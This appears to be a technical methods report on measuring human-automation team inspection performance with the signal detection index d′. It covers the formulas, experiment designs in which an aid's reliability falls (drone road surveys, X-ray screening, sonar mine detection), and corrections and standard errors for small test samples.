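# Using d′ to measure human-AI team performance when the automation's reliability changes

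## Inspection with an automated aid and what d′ measures

Inspection means sorting items into sound and defective ones, and a person often shares the work with an automated aid. In a road survey, for example, a drone photographs the surface at a series of checkpoints, and for each image a person or software must report a pothole or let the image pass. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built an online version of this task. At each checkpoint, participants chose between relying on the drone's automatic inspection and inspecting the image themselves. Later in the task, a storm made the automatic inspection much worse.

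The sensitivity index d′ (read "d-prime") measures how well an inspector distinguishes defective items from sound ones, regardless of any general tendency to answer "defect" or "no defect". It comes from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. The inspector can be a person, an automated aid, or the two working together.

The base rate is the share of inspected items that are defective. Reliability is the share of all items that the aid, working alone, judges correctly. Accuracy is the share of all items on which the final decision is correct, whether the aid or the person made it. Team d′ is d′ calculated from those final decisions, so in the road survey it pools the images the drone judged with those the person judged.

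Every decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Inspector reports a defect | Inspector passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item is defective | Hit | Miss |
| Item is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of defective items. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of sound items. These two rates determine the other two in the table, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. Both H and F are needed to judge performance, since an inspector who reports a pothole in every image has a perfect hit rate but gives the road authority no information about which images show potholes.

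### Two overlapping curves and a criterion

A dark patch on a road image may be a hole, a shadow or an old repair, and the same patch can look different to the same person an hour later. Signal detection theory represents the inspector's evidence that an item is defective as a single number. This number varies from item to item and is higher on average for defective items than for sound ones, but the two distributions overlap. In the standard model, both are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation.

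The evidence for a judgement can be expressed as one number even when the judgement draws on shape, shading and texture at once. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, explained this with an inspector who judges coins by their look, their weight and the sound they make when dropped. Any combination of these features has some probability of arising from a bad coin and some probability of arising from a good one. The ratio of the two probabilities is a single number, however many features the inspector uses, and its logarithm can serve as the evidence scale.

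The inspector then needs a criterion, the amount of evidence required before reporting a defect. In an aid, the criterion is a cut-off that a designer sets. In a person, it is closer to a degree of caution, which instructions, experience and fear of blame can all shift. On this account, a miss is a defective item whose evidence fell below the criterion, so it need not reflect a lapse of attention or a wild guess. A false alarm is a sound item whose evidence fell above the criterion.

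The hit rate is the portion of the defective curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the portion of the sound curve above it. Lowering the criterion therefore raises both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms together is to reduce the overlap between the curves. d′ captures this overlap as the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the inspector cannot tell a pothole from intact asphalt.

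### The formulas for d′ and c

Nobody can observe the curves inside a person's head, but the two rates are enough to calculate the distance between the curves. The calculation uses the z-transform, which converts a proportion p into z(p), the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) is about −0.99. Spreadsheets include this function (NORM.S.INV in Excel).

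Let the sound curve have its average at 0 and the defective curve at d′, both with a standard deviation of 1, and let the criterion sit at a point k. The share of the sound curve above k is F, which gives z(F) = −k. The share of the defective curve above k is H, which gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Researchers use d′ because the difference between the two z-values stays the same wherever the inspector puts the criterion.

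The criterion has its own measure, c, the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the point where the inspector draws the line:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A value of 0 means the inspector leans neither way. A positive value means a strict inspector, who leans towards passing items, and a negative value means a lenient one, who leans towards reporting them. Published values need care because some authors leave out the minus sign, as Stanislaw and Todorov warned. The formula in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on signal detection theory also lacks it.

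Suppose an inspector looks at 100 defective and 100 sound images and reports a pothole in 84 of the defective ones and 16 of the sound ones. Then H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, so d′ = 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2, and c = 0.

Now the road authority complains about repair crews sent out for nothing. The inspector's eyesight and the image quality stay the same, but the inspector now reports only unmistakable holes. The hit rate drops to 0.50 and the false-alarm rate to 0.023. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2, d′ is still about 2, and only c has changed, from 0 to 1. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would wrongly conclude that the inspector had got worse, because misses have more than tripled, from 16 in 100 to 50 in 100. The encyclopedia article gives an example of the opposite bias, in which a participant in a memory test has a hit rate of 0.98, a false-alarm rate of 0.50 and again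 a d′ of about 2.

| Inspector's criterion | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 0.00 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

(The small differences in d′ come from rounding the rates.)

All of this assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which may not be true for potholes. Intact road looks much the same everywhere, but holes differ in depth, wetness and shape, so the evidence from defective items may well vary more. Embrey reproduced an example by Theodor that shows how much this can matter. An observer produces three pairs of hit and false-alarm rates: 0.50 and 0.067, then 0.69 and 0.31, then 0.84 and 0.69. The usual formula gives d′ values of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which looks like a steep loss of sensitivity. But if the curve for defective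 items is twice as wide as the curve for sound ones, all three pairs fit an observer who became more lenient while their sensitivity stayed the same.

An analyst cannot tell which reading is right from "report" or "pass" decisions made at a single criterion, but can do so from graded answers. If inspectors rate their confidence on a six-point scale, for example, each boundary between neighbouring ratings acts as a separate criterion with its own hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F). The analyst plots z(H) against z(F) for these pairs and fits a straight line. A slope of 1 means the two curves are equally wide, and a slope below 1 means the defective curve is wider.

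### What d′ leaves out

*The cost of errors.* A missed pothole may break an axle and a false alarm may waste an hour of a crew's time, yet the formula for d′ has no place for either. In signal detection theory costs bear on where the criterion ought to be. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, state the standard rule. Write β for the height of the defective curve divided by the height of the sound curve at the criterion, p for the base rate, and V for the value of each outcome. An inspector working alone then gets the best average payoff at

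β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(V of a correct rejection − V of a false alarm)/(V of a hit − V of a miss)]

With curves of equal width, the matching value of c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. As an illustration, with numbers that come from neither author, suppose an inspector has a d′ of 2 and the base rate is 0.3. If both errors are equally serious, β is 2.33 and the best c is about 0.42, which is somewhat strict and gives a hit rate of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08. If a miss is ten times as serious as a false alarm, β falls to 0.23 and the best c to about −0.73. The inspector should then catch 96% of the potholes and accept false alarms on 39% of the sound images, which is a very different inspection service with the same d′.

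In practice, inspectors set their criterion according to the consequences that matter to them personally, which may differ from those that matter to their employer. Embrey gave the example of an inspector who lets more borderline items through when checking a colleague's work, because the inspector knows that too many rejections could get the colleague dismissed.

*The base rate.* H is the share of defective items that are reported and F is the share of sound items that are reported, so adding more intact road to the survey changes neither, provided the inspector keeps the same criterion. It does lower the share of reports that are true. With H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, d′ is about 2 at any base rate, but 84 of every 100 reports are true when half the images contain potholes, about 69 when the base rate is 0.3, and only about 22 when it is 0.05.

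d′ does not measure speed. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one to take 15, so a team that checks everything by hand may raise its d′ but fail to finish the route.

Team d′ would be the same whether the drone judged every image or a person of equal sensitivity did, so the human share of the decision has to be measured separately. Douer and Meyer proposed a measure for people who receive an aid's verdict and then act. It is the fraction of the uncertainty about the person's action (in the information theory sense) that remains once the aid's verdict is known. Someone who always copies the aid scores 0, and someone whose actions are unrelated to the aid's verdicts scores 1. A higher score is not necessarily better. In their experiments, people who were poor at the task sometimes relied too little on a much better system, and the result suffered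 because they took on too much of the decision.

### From radar screens to mixed teams of inspectors

The idea behind d′ dates to 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that a sensation varies randomly from one occasion to the next, so errors can help show how far apart two sensations are. For a long time, though, psychologists assumed a fixed threshold below which nobody perceives anything, and false alarms were hard to explain on that view. Some experimenters told their subjects to be more careful, and as late as 1952 Blackwell attributed false alarms to guessing and subtracted a correction for it.

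The modern theory grew out of work on detecting signals in noisy channels, especially radar. Embrey credits this work to groups at Michigan and Harvard. Wilson Tanner and John Swets published their account of visual detection in 1954. In *A homily on signal detection theory*, Green (2020) recalls joining them at Michigan as an undergraduate. In 1966, he and Swets published what became the standard textbook.

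Factory inspection came a little later, and Embrey names a 1969 paper by Wallack and Adams as the first published application there. Their inspectors searched samples of 260 electrical cables for nicked or abraded wires, in lots with 5, 15, 25 or 35% defective, and knew the notional payoff for each outcome. The inspectors' criteria did not follow the optimal rule or even fall in the right order across the four lots. Embrey criticized Wallack and Adams for not checking whether the two curves were equally wide. Embrey also objected to how they handled inspectors with no false alarms or no misses, for whom d′ cannot be calculated directly. They had used an unreported approximation that inflated the averages.

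Embrey's first study, in 1970, examined people scanning photographs of particle tracks. A year later, Sheehan and Drury used the method on inspectors of steel hooks. One woman's results were anomalous because she was rejecting good hooks for a surface blemish she should have ignored. Embrey thought most highly of Drury and Addison's 1973 study, which followed a glassworks for 23 weeks. Partway through, the firm began giving inspectors much faster feedback from a second set of examiners, and the inspectors' d′ rose. In his thesis, Embrey also studied how people respond when the base rate changes. His observers could adjust their criterion appropriately between sessions if they received feedback, and within a session if they were warned beforehand.

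Machines play little part in this early work. Embrey cites a 1973 estimate that 90% of inspection in the United Kingdom depended on the unaided human operator, and he thought machines were very unlikely ever to handle the whole range of quality judgements. In the 1980s Robert Sorkin and colleagues began to apply signal detection theory to operators who work with automated alarms. O'Brien and Feldman continued this line of work for NASA in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*. Their operators judged from four gauges whether a system was failing, with advice from an automated expert whose d′ the experimenters set at values from 0.19 to 2.77. The operators' d′ rose at an increasing rate as the expert's d′ rose, so they could not have been using only the gauges or only the advice. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks*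 (1993) uses signal detection theory to analyse ways to combine a person with a camera system in factories. It starts from the limited value of inspecting everything again, since each further round tends to catch a smaller share of the remaining defects.

In the version of the theory that Douer and Meyer use, an aided decision involves two detectors, the aid and the person, each with its own d′ and criterion. The aid's verdict changes the odds that an item is defective, so the person should apply a lower criterion after the aid reports a defect and a higher one after it passes the item. The shift can be large. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the aid has H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, the base rate is 0.3, both kinds of error have equal cost, and the person's errors are independent of the aid's. The formula above then gives the person a best β of 0.44 after a report and about 12 after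 a pass.

In that model, reliance, meaning what the person does with the aid, consists of following its advice. In Okamura and Yamada's road survey, the participant instead either judges each image alone or leaves it entirely to the drone. Team d′ then depends on how well each of them judges and on which images the participant hands over.

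## Designing a test in which the aid's reliability changes

### Who decides about each item

A tester first has to choose whether participants will hand items to the aid or take its advice, because the two arrangements produce different records.

In the road survey, the tester scores the drone's verdict when the participant pressed "Auto" and the participant's own report when they pressed "Manual". Participants choose before they see any verdict and cannot overrule the drone afterwards. The tester can measure reliance directly from the log, as the manual rate (the share of items the participant chooses to inspect without the aid). The log contains no human judgement of the items that went to the drone.

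When the aid advises on every item, only the person's final answer counts. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had an aid mark each baggage image "Danger" or "Safe" before the participant pressed one key for a forbidden item and another for none. Reliance is harder to see in this design, because someone who answers "present" after a "Danger" message may have followed the aid or may have spotted the item themselves. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) addressed this by putting the photographs on a separate display from a joystick task. Participants kept a drifting circle centred with the joystick, heard "Danger" when a threat detector raised an alarm, and had to leave the joystick task to see the photographs. Anyone who reported a threat without switching displays had relied on the aid.

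The timing of the advice also matters. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared cues shown with the image, cues that participants could choose to call up, and cues shown only after participants had searched for themselves. Showing the cues after the search reduced misses overall without adding false alarms, while few participants used the optional cues. Findings from one arrangement may not apply to another. According to Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, people's dependence on an always-present aid varies with its accuracy and the difficulty of the task, but a small body of research suggests a different pattern when people switch the aid on themselves.

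Some systems clear items without showing them to anyone. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews software that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones without a radiologist's direct involvement. Zhou's experiment included a similar mode, which hid every image that the aid classified as safe. Zhou left this mode out of the d′ comparison because it changes which decisions the operator can make.

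Zhou's 70% reliable aid flags 21 of the 30 images that contain a forbidden item and 21 of the 70 harmless ones. The operator sees only those 42 images and has no chance to find the other nine forbidden items. Scoring only the 42 images leaves those nine misses out of the record, while scoring all 100 limits the hit rate to 0.70 however good the operator is.

In a hypothetical example (not Zhou's), the operator has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 on the visible images, with errors independent of the aid's. For those images, d′ is about 2 and c is 0, but over all 100 images d′ is about 1.9 and c is about 0.7. The operator appears much stricter over the full set, even though their judgments of the images have not changed. Counts of missed items and of images checked are therefore safer measures for comparing this mode with the others.

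### Person alone, aid alone and team

A full test measures d′ for the person alone, the aid alone and the team, each under good and bad conditions. The aid's two values are easy to get because the tester can score its answers on the same items without participants. Testers are more tempted to skip the person's two values, but these are needed because the bad conditions may affect the person too. For example, fog that makes the software less accurate may also make the same photograph harder for a person to judge.

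Okamura and Yamada assumed that people would cope with degraded images better than the software would. They checked this on the images that participants had chosen to inspect by hand. Accuracy on these was 0.81 in good weather and 0.86 in bad, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring, but few participants inspected by hand in good weather, and those who did may have been the ones who were confident at it. A short block in each kind of weather with the "Auto" button disabled would have measured everyone's manual accuracy.

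Poor baselines also limit how others can use the results. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, pooled experiments on imperfect aids to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. It dropped four of the 16 studies in an earlier review because the unaided condition was not comparable with the aided one, and three more because they compared unaided work only with an average over several reliability levels. It also required that people could see all the raw data with or without the aid, because otherwise the unaided condition would measure the loss of information as well as the loss of advice.

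Even a proper unaided block can mislead if it comes too early. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 adults with no experience of mine detection to find mines in sonar images. In some blocks, an automated target recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. After a training block with feedback, each participant completed two unaided blocks of 50 images and two aided blocks of 100. Average accuracy was 70% in the first unaided block, 84% in the second, and 81% and 82% in the two aided blocks.

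Accuracy with the aid was 11 or 12 percentage points higher than in the first unaided block but 2 or 3 points lower than in the second, so a tester who had run only the first would have reported that the aid improved accuracy. The d′ results followed the same pattern, and d′ was significantly lower in the aided block with more false alarms than in the second unaided block. The training block was too short, so participants were still learning what a mine looks like when scoring began.

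More practice before the test can reduce learning during it, but a pass mark does not guarantee that learning has finished. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, participants practised a military command task for 20 trials, and for another 20 if they had not reached 70% correct. Everyone then did 50 trials unaided, 50 with an aid that was always right and 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Because the unaided trials always came first, any further learning would make the aid look more helpful than it was.

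Varying the order of conditions across participants spreads the effects of learning over the conditions, and unaided blocks both early and late make it possible to measure how much participants learned. Another option is a control group that never gets the aid. Sauer (2018) describes a luggage-screening experiment in which 20 of 140 participants worked without support. However, a control group doesn't provide each aided participant's own unaided d′, which is needed to compare a team with its members.

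In the drone experiment, good weather always came first, and manual accuracy rose from 0.81 at the first three checkpoints to 0.90 at the last three. If the storm's fog made potholes harder to see, participants' growing skill could have hidden the effect. A group that flew the whole route in good weather would show how much people improve with practice alone.

### Setting the aid

Testers usually simulate the aid, which lets them decide in advance which items it gets wrong. The easiest aid to specify has equal hit and correct-rejection rates. Call both of them r. Its reliability is then also r at any base rate, because it judges the same share of defective and sound items correctly. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − r, and since z(1 − r) = −z(r),

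d′ = z(r) − z(1 − r) = 2z(r)

Zhou set up three aids this way, at a base rate of 0.3. The table gives their expected verdicts per 100 images. The last two columns are calculated from Zhou's counts.

| Reliability | d′ | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 21 | 21 | 50% | 84% |
| 80% | 1.68 | 24 | 14 | 63% | 90% |
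| 90% | 2.56 | 27 | 7 | 79% | 95% |

An alarm from the 70% reliable aid is correct only half the time. Of every 100 images, 30 contain a forbidden item and 70 do not. The aid correctly flags 70% of the 30 and wrongly flags 30% of the 70, which is 21 images in each case. An alarm is still informative because it raises the chance of a forbidden item from 30% to 50%, while a pass lowers it to about 16%.

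The share of alarms that are right is the value of an alarm, which the literature calls the positive predictive value. With base rate p, it is

value of an alarm = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter on airport screening research, cites several studies in which people complied with an aid more readily as this value rose. A tester who wants to understand why people follow or ignore alarms therefore needs to know this value, which d′ alone does not provide.

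The probability that an alarm is right depends on the base rate, so the base rate in the test should be close to the one in service. Testers like high base rates because they need enough defective items to estimate the hit rate, but a high base rate also makes alarms more believable. Knocton and colleagues put a mine in half their images. In one of their aided blocks, the aid had a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24, so 79% of its alarms were right. If only 5% of the images had contained mines, about 16% of the same aid's alarms would have been right. The base rate should also be the same before and after the aid gets worse, because a change in the base rate would itself change the probability that an alarm is right.

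The hit and correct-rejection rates of an aid in service can differ, and many pairs of rates can give the same reliability figure. The table shows four aids from the experiments that Rein and colleagues collected.

| Task | Reliability | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight | 60% | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| Aircraft flight | 60% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
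| Artificial detection task | 95% | 40% | 3% | 40% |
| Artificial visual search | 95% | 95% | 5% | 66% |

The two aids with 95% reliability have d′ values of about 1.6 and 3.3, calculated from these rounded rates. The first misses most of its targets, but targets are so rare in its task that this barely lowers its reliability. When the base rate of defects is 0.3, an aid that passes every item is 70% reliable but cannot tell defective items from sound ones. A test report should therefore give the aid's hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate for each period.

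Okamura and Yamada report that the drone had a reliability of 90% and a d′ of 1.8 in good weather, and a reliability of 50% and a d′ of 0.1 in bad weather. They do not give its hit and false-alarm rates. If its miss and false-alarm rates were equal, d′ would be 2.56 in good weather and 0 in bad. Unequal error rates cannot explain the good-weather figure, because at a base rate of 0.3, no pair of hit and false-alarm rates with a d′ of 1.8 gets more than about 84% of items right (calculated for this report). A correction for small samples might explain it, but checking this would require the hit and false-alarm rates.

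Rounding can also change the aid's d′. Du and colleagues specified d′ values of 1.5 and 3, then rounded the resulting outcome counts to whole numbers for blocks of 50 trials. These rounded counts give d′ values of about 1.6 and 2.7. It is better to calculate the aid's d′ from the verdicts participants received than to quote the intended value.

The tester must also choose how much reliability should change. If people hand items over to the aid, one reliability level should be above a person's unaided accuracy and the other below it, so that the better choice reverses when reliability changes. Okamura and Yamada told participants that manual inspection succeeded 75% of the time on average, so a drone at 90% was worth using and a drone at 50% was not. If reliability had fallen only from 95% to 85%, participants would still have been right to keep pressing "Auto". If the aid gives advice instead,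 the level at which it starts to help is less certain. Rein and colleagues estimated this level at about 65%, but their 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72% is too wide to determine which levels to test.

### Making the reliability change

In the drone experiment, reliability fell from 90% to 50% between one checkpoint and the next, just as thunder sounded, the view darkened and an on-screen reliability indicator dropped. A sudden change lets the tester count how many items pass before people react, but with so many changes at once, the tester can't tell what they are reacting to. Someone who starts inspecting by hand may have noticed the drone's errors or read the indicator, or may just distrust drones in thunderstorms. Two extra groups would help to separate these explanations, one that hears the storm while the drone stays at 90% and one whose drone gets worse in clear weather with no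 change on the indicator.

If participants aren't told that the aid's reliability will change, they can detect the change only from their experience with the aid. In the first experiment of *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants classified vessels with an aid that was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. After 40 vessels, it became 75% reliable for both groups, without the participants being told. Any differences between the groups after that point could be attributed to their earlier experience. A later experiment added a group whose aid was 75% reliable throughout, to show how behaviour drifts when reliability is constant.

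The same experiment fixed the number of correct verdicts in every batch. In the 90% condition, for example, the aid was right on all eight vessels in one batch and on seven of eight in each of the other four. Fixing the number matters most when periods are short. If each verdict instead has an independent 90% chance of being right, about 53% of participants will see no error in six items. An aid cannot be exactly 90% correct over six items, because five correct is 83% and six is 100%, but fixing the number still makes the aid equally accurate for every participant.

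If participants aren't told that the aid's reliability has changed, the experiment tests whether they can discover the change, which depends on the feedback they get. Du and colleagues told participants after every trial whether their detection had been correct, so the aid's errors were immediately apparent. Okamura and Yamada showed the road image next to the drone's verdict for three seconds but never gave the right answer, because it would not be available at that point in a real survey. Their participants had to spot the drone's mistakes for themselves. A test with full feedback will probably make people seem to adapt faster than they would in real use.

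Reliability can also change in steps over several blocks, as it might when a lens slowly gets dirty. This suits a tester who wants to know how bad the aid must become before people change their behaviour, but it makes the effects of time and reliability easy to confuse. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* addresses this by giving one group an aid that improves and another an aid that deteriorates. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* used the same kind of comparison, and its results show why both groups are needed. Performance followed the aid's reliability in both groups, more closely where reliability was falling, but trust declined even in the group whose aid was improving. A tester who had used only the deteriorating aid would have concluded that people had noticed the decline and adjusted their trust.

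Some experiments compare levels of reliability without exposing anyone to an unexpected change. Zhou assigned six people to each level and told them which one they had. This between-participants design avoids carry-over from a better aid to a worse one, but in such small groups a few sharp-eyed people can produce a difference by themselves. Du and colleagues gave every participant a block at each level, so that each person served as their own comparison, and announced the level beforehand. Half the participants went from the better aid to the worse one and half went the other way, so the averages describe the effect of the level and cannot show whether people keep over-trusting an aid after its reliability falls. To study that, a tester needs to put the more reliable period first and include a control group to account for practice and fatigue.

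If the tester announces the change, the wording of the announcement can affect the results. Du and colleagues described the same aids to three groups in different ways. For the less reliable aid, one group learned that it was right 74% of the time overall. The second learned that 54% of its alarms and 92% of its passes were right. The third learned that it caught 87% of threats and correctly passed 69% of clear scenes. When this aid stayed silent, participants who knew how often its passes were right trusted its silence without checking 84% of the time, compared with 47% in the group that knew the overall reliability and 38% in the group that knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. That last group also had the lowest combined scores on the two tasks. The test report should still give hit and false-alarm rates, but they are a poor way to describe the aid to its users.

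Bad conditions can also change the kind of error an aid makes. In rain, a drone may mistake puddles for potholes or miss potholes filled with water. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 participants a drone collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Participants acted on its alarms more often when it was prone to misses, and trusted its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. If the storm changes both the number of errors and the balance between misses and false alarms, the tester cannot tell which change affected people's behaviour. Setting the hit rate equal to the correct-rejection rate within each period avoids this problem. A tester who wants to study the balance itself can vary it while holding reliability constant.

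Knocton and colleagues changed the aid's criterion between two aided blocks while keeping its overall performance about the same. The aid was right on 83% of images in both blocks, with a d′ of about 2, but it had a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.12 in one block, and rates of 0.90 and 0.24 in the other. Before each block, the researchers told half the participants how many false alarms to expect and that the aid might find fewer or more mines as a result. The other half were told nothing, and their own criterion moved with the aid's, so they reported mines more readily when it raised more false alarms. The informed group's criterion did not change significantly between the blocks. Informed participants also trusted the aid more, but their d′ was no better than that of the uninformed group. Measuring only d′ would therefore have missed the briefing's effect on the criterion.

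The briefing overstated how often the aid would give false alarms, an error other testers can avoid. The script gave the false alarm rate as 24% or 12% "of the trials", but those percentages applied only to the images without a mine, which were half of the total. False alarms occurred on 12% or 6% of all trials, so the informed participants expected twice as many as they got.

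## Calculating d′ from a limited number of inspections

A test of 100 images at a base rate of 0.3 gives each participant 30 images with potholes and 70 without. Another 100 images from the same road would give slightly different hit and false-alarm rates, and so a different d′. This chance variation is large when there are few images. A perfect score is a separate problem because it makes d′ infinite.

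### Perfect scores

An inspector who finds all 30 potholes has a hit rate of 1. No finite point on the normal curve has the whole area to its left, so z(1) is infinite and d′ is too. A false-alarm rate of 0 has the same effect, because z(0) is minus infinity. Excel returns an error in both cases.

Taken literally, an infinite d′ means the inspector will never make a mistake. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, considers chance a more reasonable explanation for the infinite value. An inspector who finds 95% of potholes in the long run will find every pothole in about one in five tests with 30 potholes, and in about 90% of tests with two.

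Analysts use two main corrections:

- The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind that rate. It leaves all other rates alone.
- The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), which adds 1 to each total. The hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5)/(defective items + 1) and the false-alarm rate becomes (false alarms + 0.5)/(sound items + 1). Its advocates apply it to all data, whether or not a rate is extreme.

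Hautus compared the rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of d′, criterion and number of trials (20 to 400). The log-linear rule usually came closer to the true d′ and always underestimated it, while the 1/(2N) rule could underestimate or overestimate it. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 under the log-linear rule and 3.12 under the 1/(2N) rule. Both rules did badly when the simulated observer said "yes" to almost everything. At a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.95, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average of 0.56 from 100 trials.

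The log-linear rule is the better default for an inspection test, provided the tester applies it to every condition and publishes the raw counts. In *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, Suero, Privado and Botella (2017) chose the 1/(2N) rule instead, partly because Kadlec had objected that Hautus simulated unrealistically extreme criteria. That objection to the 0.56 is fair, but Hautus also ran the simulations with a neutral criterion, and the log-linear rule still gave the less biased estimates, at least above 50 trials.

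A third option is to drop the perfect scores or run those participants again. This also distorts the result, although it looks less arbitrary. *The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996) shows this by calculating the average estimate exactly. With eight signal and eight noise trials and a true d′ of 3, the average is 2.64 under the 1/(2N) rule and 2.06 if the analyst drops the perfect scores.

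Both corrections also wrongly give a nonzero d′ when an inspector gives the same answer to every item and the base rate is not one half. Suppose an aid passes all 100 images, and therefore finds none of the 30 potholes and raises no false alarms. Its answers do not distinguish images with potholes from those without, but the log-linear rule gives it a d′ of 0.31 and the 1/(2N) rule gives 0.32 (own calculation). More images at the same base rate will not remove this error. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 0 or both are 1, and the tester should do so here.

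### The ceiling on d′

Since a perfect score now produces a finite number, that number is the highest d′ the test can give. Take two potholes and four sound images, a plausible mix for one of the six-image periods in the drone experiment. Under the 1/(2N) rule, a perfect score becomes H = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and F = 1/8 = 0.125, so

d′ = 0.67 + 1.15 = 1.82

Under the log-linear rule, H = 2.5/3 = 0.83 and F = 0.5/5 = 0.10, so

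d′ = 0.97 + 1.28 = 2.25

An inspector with a true d′ of 4 cannot score above this ceiling. The two ceilings differ only because the analyst chose a different rule for each. The table gives the ceilings for larger tests at the same or nearly the same base rate (own calculations).

| Defective items | Sound items | Ceiling, 1/(2N) rule | Ceiling, log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.82 | 2.25 |
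| 6 | 14 | 3.19 | 3.30 |
| 15 | 35 | 4.02 | 4.06 |
| 30 | 70 | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| 60 | 140 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

With 30 defective and 70 sound items, the choice of rule hardly matters, and the ceiling is far above most inspectors' d′. With six items, the choice matters even for ordinary inspectors, because they often get everything right by luck. An inspector with a true d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion gets all six right about 35% of the time.

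A low ceiling also makes real differences look smaller. For inspectors with neutral criteria and true d′ values of 1, 2 and 3, the average log-linear estimates from two potholes and four sound images are 0.82, 1.49 and 1.92 (own calculation). If a storm cut a team's d′ from 3 to 2, the estimate would fall by only about 0.4 on average.

This matters when a tester compares a long spell of good weather with a short storm. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which 20 people each judged 20 signals and 20 non-signals, and another 20 people each judged 80 signals and 80 non-signals. Everyone had a true d′ of 2.56, and Miller used the 1/(2N) rule. In 8.8% of the experiments, a standard test found a significantly higher d′ in the group with fewer trials, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Miller advises using equal numbers of items in the conditions, or enough items that the bias no longer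 matters. Enough is roughly 50 to 100 of each type for a d′ below 3, but it can be 1,000 as d′ approaches 5.

### The standard error and an interval

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. Gourevitch and Galanter published an approximate formula for it in 1967. If N_d is the number of defective items and N_s the number of sound ones,

SE(d′) ≈ √{ H(1 − H)/[N_d × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[N_s × φ(z(F))²] }

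Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, or NORM.S.DIST(z, FALSE) in Excel. H(1 − H)/N_d is the usual sampling variance of a proportion, and dividing it by the squared height converts it to the scale of z. When a rate is near 0 or 1, the curve is low and a small change in the rate changes z a lot, so the estimate is imprecise.

Suppose a participant finds 25 of 30 potholes and raises 7 false alarms on 70 sound images. The whole calculation, with the log-linear rule, runs as follows:

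1. The corrected rates are H = 25.5/31 = 0.823 and F = 7.5/71 = 0.106.
2. Their z-values are 0.925 and −1.250.
3. d′ is 0.925 + 1.250 = 2.18, and c is 0.16.
4. The two terms under the square root are 0.072 for the potholes and 0.040 for the sound images, so the standard error is √0.112, or 0.34.
5. The approximate 95% interval is 2.18 ± 1.96 × 0.34, or about 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is wide for 100 inspections, and halving its width would take about 400. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the 30 potholes.

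To find out whether d′ fell, the tester needs a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose the same participant finds 20 of 30 potholes in the storm, with 21 false alarms on 70 sound images. Then d′ is 0.93 with a standard error of 0.28. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 0.44. d′ fell by 1.24, with an interval from about 0.4 to 2.1. The tester can be fairly confident that d′ fell, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

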